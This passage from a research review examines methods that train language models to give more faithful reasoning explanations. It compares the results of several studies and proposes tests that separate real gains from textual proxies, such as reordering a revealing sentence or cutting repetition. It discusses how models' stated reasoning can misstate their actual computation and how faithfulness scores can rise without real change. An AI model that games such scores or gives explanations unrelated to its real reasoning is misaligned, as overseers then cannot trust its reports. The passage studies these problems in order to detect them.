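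The corruption tests are meant to measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and a test could do that perfectly and still score near 0.5 here. "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both lead to "no", so deleting either one should have about the same effect. Metrics with only two possible values scored close to zero, largely because the formula counts a tie as a failure. For example, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 on facts with Qwen.

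### Training on one score and testing with the others

Sun and colleagues tested whether training that raises one faithfulness score also raises the others, which does not require known labels. They trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, using both SFT and DPO. In each run, they chose training examples using one of five scores: early answering, inserted mistakes, filler, paraphrasing or unlearning. They used a sixth score, CC-SHAP, only for testing.

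| Trained on | Tested on | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| One corruption test | Other corruption tests, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One corruption test | Other corruption tests, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

If training moved the untrained scores at random, about half of them would rise. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two families of metrics are linked and that unlearning is the more reliable training target, because its gains carry over more consistently.

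The second conclusion depends on excluding one run, in which they trained Llama with SFT on LogiQA using the unlearning score. In that run, all four corruption scores fell and CC-SHAP rose by 0.0001. They excluded it because its scores were exceptionally poor. Including it makes the LogiQA result 24 of 30, so training on unlearning raised the other scores in 80% of cases overall. Training on a corruption test raised the unlearning score in 83% of cases, a figure that includes Llama's other four SFT runs on LogiQA, all of which improved the unlearning score.

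The gains were also small. Training directly on the unlearning score, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, raised it by an average of 0.048 on OpenBookQA and 0.032 on LogiQA, or about one extra step in every 20 to 30. Training on the filler test raised it about 80% as much, by 0.040 and 0.026, but training on inserted mistakes raised it by only 0.010 on OpenBookQA. Training on the unlearning score raised the four corruption scores, which run from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.007 on OpenBookQA and 0.017 on LogiQA without the excluded run.

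The averages hide large differences between models. For Gemma on LogiQA, training on a corruption test raised the unlearning score in only three of eight runs and lowered it in the other five. Sun and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test questions, and all five drops were too large to attribute to the choice of questions. Resampling does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training, which matters when the effects are this small.

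Some of the metrics conflict. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 runs, including all six on OpenBookQA. A model that becomes sensitive to every edit will do better on the mistake test and worse on the paraphrase test. The conflict is avoidable, since Akter and colleagues' models became both more sensitive to corrupted steps and more stable under paraphrase.

Sun and colleagues got much larger gains by adding the weight changes from Llama's early-answering model to those from its filler model. The early-answering score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.121 to 0.376, compared with 0.148 after training on early answering alone. The paraphrase score, which is best at zero, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. They don't report accuracy for the merged models, so these models may rely more on their reasoning or may just be easier to disturb.

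### What the scores rewarded

To see what had changed, Sun and colleagues read the Qwen responses to OpenBookQA questions whose scores rose most after DPO. They took the 20 largest gains on each of the four corruption tests. These gains came from 27 questions, 15 of which were in the top 20 for more than one test.

In the shared cases, the reasoning often supported the answer better after training. One question was what decaying vegetation helps make possible. The original model wrote that gasoline does not specifically relate to decaying vegetation, then chose gas-powered motors anyway. The trained model explained that gasoline comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation. The early-answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

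A model's reasoning can support its answer better without being more correct. When asked which brake pads would stop a car fastest, the trained model chose the wet ones and gave the false reason that water increases friction. That reason supports the answer, and the early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Four of the 15 shared cases ended in a wrong answer.

Two large gains appeared only with early answering. In one, the question asks for evidence that fur color is inherited, and the right answer is that kittens look like their parents. The original reasoning began with the statement that parents pass on their fur color, which reveals the answer. The trained model went through the options first, and its score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret the original reasoning as a justification for an answer already chosen. But moving the revealing sentence later raises this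 score whether or not the model reasons differently, so the order of the sentences could be a textual proxy.

Eight responses showed gains only with inserted mistakes. Their average length fell from 899 to 730 characters, mostly because the model repeated itself less, and all eight answers stayed correct. With less repetition, one altered word has a larger effect. But on LogiQA, Qwen's average response length changed by less than 5%, except after training on the filler test, when it rose from 284 to 324 tokens.

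The largest gains in the unlearning score came from mostly different questions. Some responses to these questions linked their answer more clearly to the fact supplied with the question. Others kept almost the same wording, including one whose score rose by 0.77. This could mean that training changed the computation more than the text, but random damage from unlearning would produce the same pattern.

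Even so, unlearning and a corruption test picked the same response as the best of 40 for 15% to 25% of the training examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The two kinds of score may simply both favor reasoning that supports its answer. Sun and colleagues say they measured whether the metrics agree, not whether any of them is valid.

### Checking for a textual proxy

A score can rise because the explanation changed to fit the computation, because the computation changed to fit the explanation, or because the model adopted a textual proxy. Seven tests can help a developer tell which of these happened, and three of them are mainly for detecting a proxy.

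If a developer trained a model on inserted words, testing it on a new kind of change, such as an added opinion, shows whether it learned to report influences or only to comment on stray adverbs. Passing is stronger evidence when the new change is very different from the old one. Hase and Potts' models did well on new cues, but those cues named an answer, as the training cues had. There was no transfer between cues and general counterfactuals, which differ much more. Failing suggests that the model learned a proxy, although it may have learned a real skill that covers only one kind of influence.

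Tests with new changes also need a control for chance. Hase and Potts' new cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 16% of the time. But two samples from the same prompt differed 4% of the time, so up to a quarter of the apparent influences may have been random.

An *untrained metric* shows whether the gain depends on one way of measuring. Its errors should differ from those of the metric used in training. Removing a hint and altering a reasoning step are good checks on each other, but two formulas applied to the same word scores are not. If the second metric doesn't rise, the model may have learned the first metric's errors. But the two metrics may measure different properties, or the second may be a poor metric, which the results from edited models make quite plausible.

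The rate of *false mentions*, meaning mentions of cues that didn't influence the answer, shows whether a model names cues regardless of their influence. Suppose training raises the mention rate from 20% to 80% for influential cues and from 5% to 60% for cues with no influence. The gap between the two rates has grown only from 15 points to 20, so the model has mostly learned to mention cues more often. It passes if mentions rise for influential cues and stay rare for the others.

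### Checking whether the behavior changed

An *answer-only baseline* measures how well a simulator predicts the model's behavior without seeing its explanations. Suppose that after training, the simulator's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% with the explanations and from 65% to 80% without them. The explanations add five points both before and after training, so the whole gain comes from more predictable behavior. If accuracy rises only with the explanations, they have become more informative.

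Hase and Potts' method passed this test on cues. In one experiment, they trained gpt-oss-120b on school science questions, and the simulator's score for detecting influential cues rose from 0.613 to 0.837. When the simulator didn't see the reasoning, its score barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.572.

A developer should also compare the original and trained models' answers on ordinary prompts, which contain no inserted words or cues. If the answers match, a change in behavior probably doesn't explain the gain. If they differ, the computation has changed, which could be good or bad depending on the model's purpose.

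Accuracy alone is a weak version of this test, because two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on 40% of questions if they get different questions wrong. A large change in accuracy is still informative. Qwen's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by almost 20 points in one of Sun and colleagues' runs, so at least 19% of its answers must have changed.

Some prompts should come from outside the training set. Admoni and colleagues report that accuracy changed very little on the datasets they trained on. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on CODAH, another set of commonsense questions, fell from 81.3% to 77.7% after they trained it on ECQA. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on new datasets changed by less than 1.5 points.

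To limit such changes, Hase and Potts also trained the model on many of its answers to uncued questions. Its accuracy on a separate set of science and engineering questions stayed at 90%.

### Linking the explanation to the computation

In one set-up, Admoni and colleagues paired the tuned explainer with the old decider. This rules out changed decisions as the source of a gain, so any gain must come from the explanations, although a textual proxy could also produce it.

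Admoni and colleagues' two models performed very differently on this test. With LIME, when the original model made the decisions, Llama 3.1 8B kept 85% of its gain on ECQA and all of its gain on ARC-Easy, while Llama 3.2 3B kept only 6% on ECQA and 33% on ARC-Easy. After training on ECQA, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations on CODAH fitted its own new decisions better than before, but fitted the original model's decisions slightly worse.

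A failure here is ambiguous because a model that has learned to describe its own current behavior should describe the old model less well, as happened in *Introspective Coupling*. The developer therefore needs to score the model's descriptions against both the old model's decisions and the new model's.

Cheah and colleagues write in one place that their evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, and in another that training and evaluation both use the original model's, so it is unclear which they used. Changed behavior could explain some of their gains if the evaluation used the current decisions, but not if it used the original ones.

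For reasoning written before the answer, the developer can give the trained model's reasoning to the original model and repeat the corruption tests. If the score is still higher than before training, changes in the text are raising it, as in the fur example. If the score rises only when the trained model reads the text, that model relies more on its written reasoning than the original did.

The most direct test is an *intervention on internals*, in which the developer changes part of the computation behind an answer, keeps the prompt the same, and checks whether the explanation changes to match. A model that relies on a rule about the prompt's wording can't pass, because the wording hasn't changed. The activation swaps in *Introspective Coupling* are one such test.

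The explanation should name the new cause, not just change in some way, because random damage could alter both outputs. To check this, a developer could edit the weights of two copies of the trained model so that both answer "no" about Rihanna for different reasons, then ask each copy to explain its answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that Qwen's own explanations, before any training for faithfulness, often failed to mention the edited fact on the analogy and counting tasks. If the explanation does not change, the developer must check that the edit worked.

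### How five methods do on the tests

The table applies the seven tests to five methods. "Not reported" means that the paper gives no result for that test.

| Test | Cheah and colleagues | Admoni and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Hase and Potts | *Introspective Coupling* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of change | Little transfer between words and opinions | Small gains on new questions, with the same kind of change | Not reported | Strong on new cues, no transfer between cues and general counterfactuals | Each model trained on one kind of cue |
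| Untrained metric | Modest gain on yes-or-no questions about influence | No gain across attribution methods | Most scores rose, by small amounts | Not reported | Activation patching supports the gain |
| False mentions | The reward and the score both penalize them | Not reported | Not reported | Below 3% on SNLI | Count as errors |
| Answer-only baseline | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Flat for cues, but rose on some general questions | A retrained outside model scored 78.5%, against 88% for the model itself |
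| Ordinary prompts | Not reported | Accuracy steady on training datasets; on new ones, lower for the larger model and about the same for the smaller | Accuracy rose in all OpenBookQA runs | Accuracy usually within two points | The penalty reduced drift but did not remove it |
| Tuned explainer, old decider | Unclear which decisions they used | Most of the gain remains for the larger model, little for the smaller | Not reported | Not reported | Explanations fit the new behavior better than the old |
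| Intervention on internals | Not reported | Not reported | Unlearning score usually rose | Not reported | Answers and explanations moved together |

False mentions matter less for Admoni and colleagues and for Sun and colleagues, because their labels do not depend on whether an explanation names a cue. The other gaps are more serious. Hase and Potts provide the strongest evidence that explanations became more informative, but all of it comes from simulators. *Introspective Coupling* has the strongest evidence that explanations are linked to the model's computation, but it covers only short replies to a fixed question about one kind of cue.

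Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. Cheah and colleagues' test sets contain about 2,000 examples each, so rerunning a trained model with and without each inserted word would take about 4,000 short answers per set. The results would show how many of the original influence labels still hold and how much of the gain could come from changed decisions. The developer could also test Hase and Potts' models with a second metric, without new training, by removing the sentence in which the model defers to a cue and checking whether the answer changes back.
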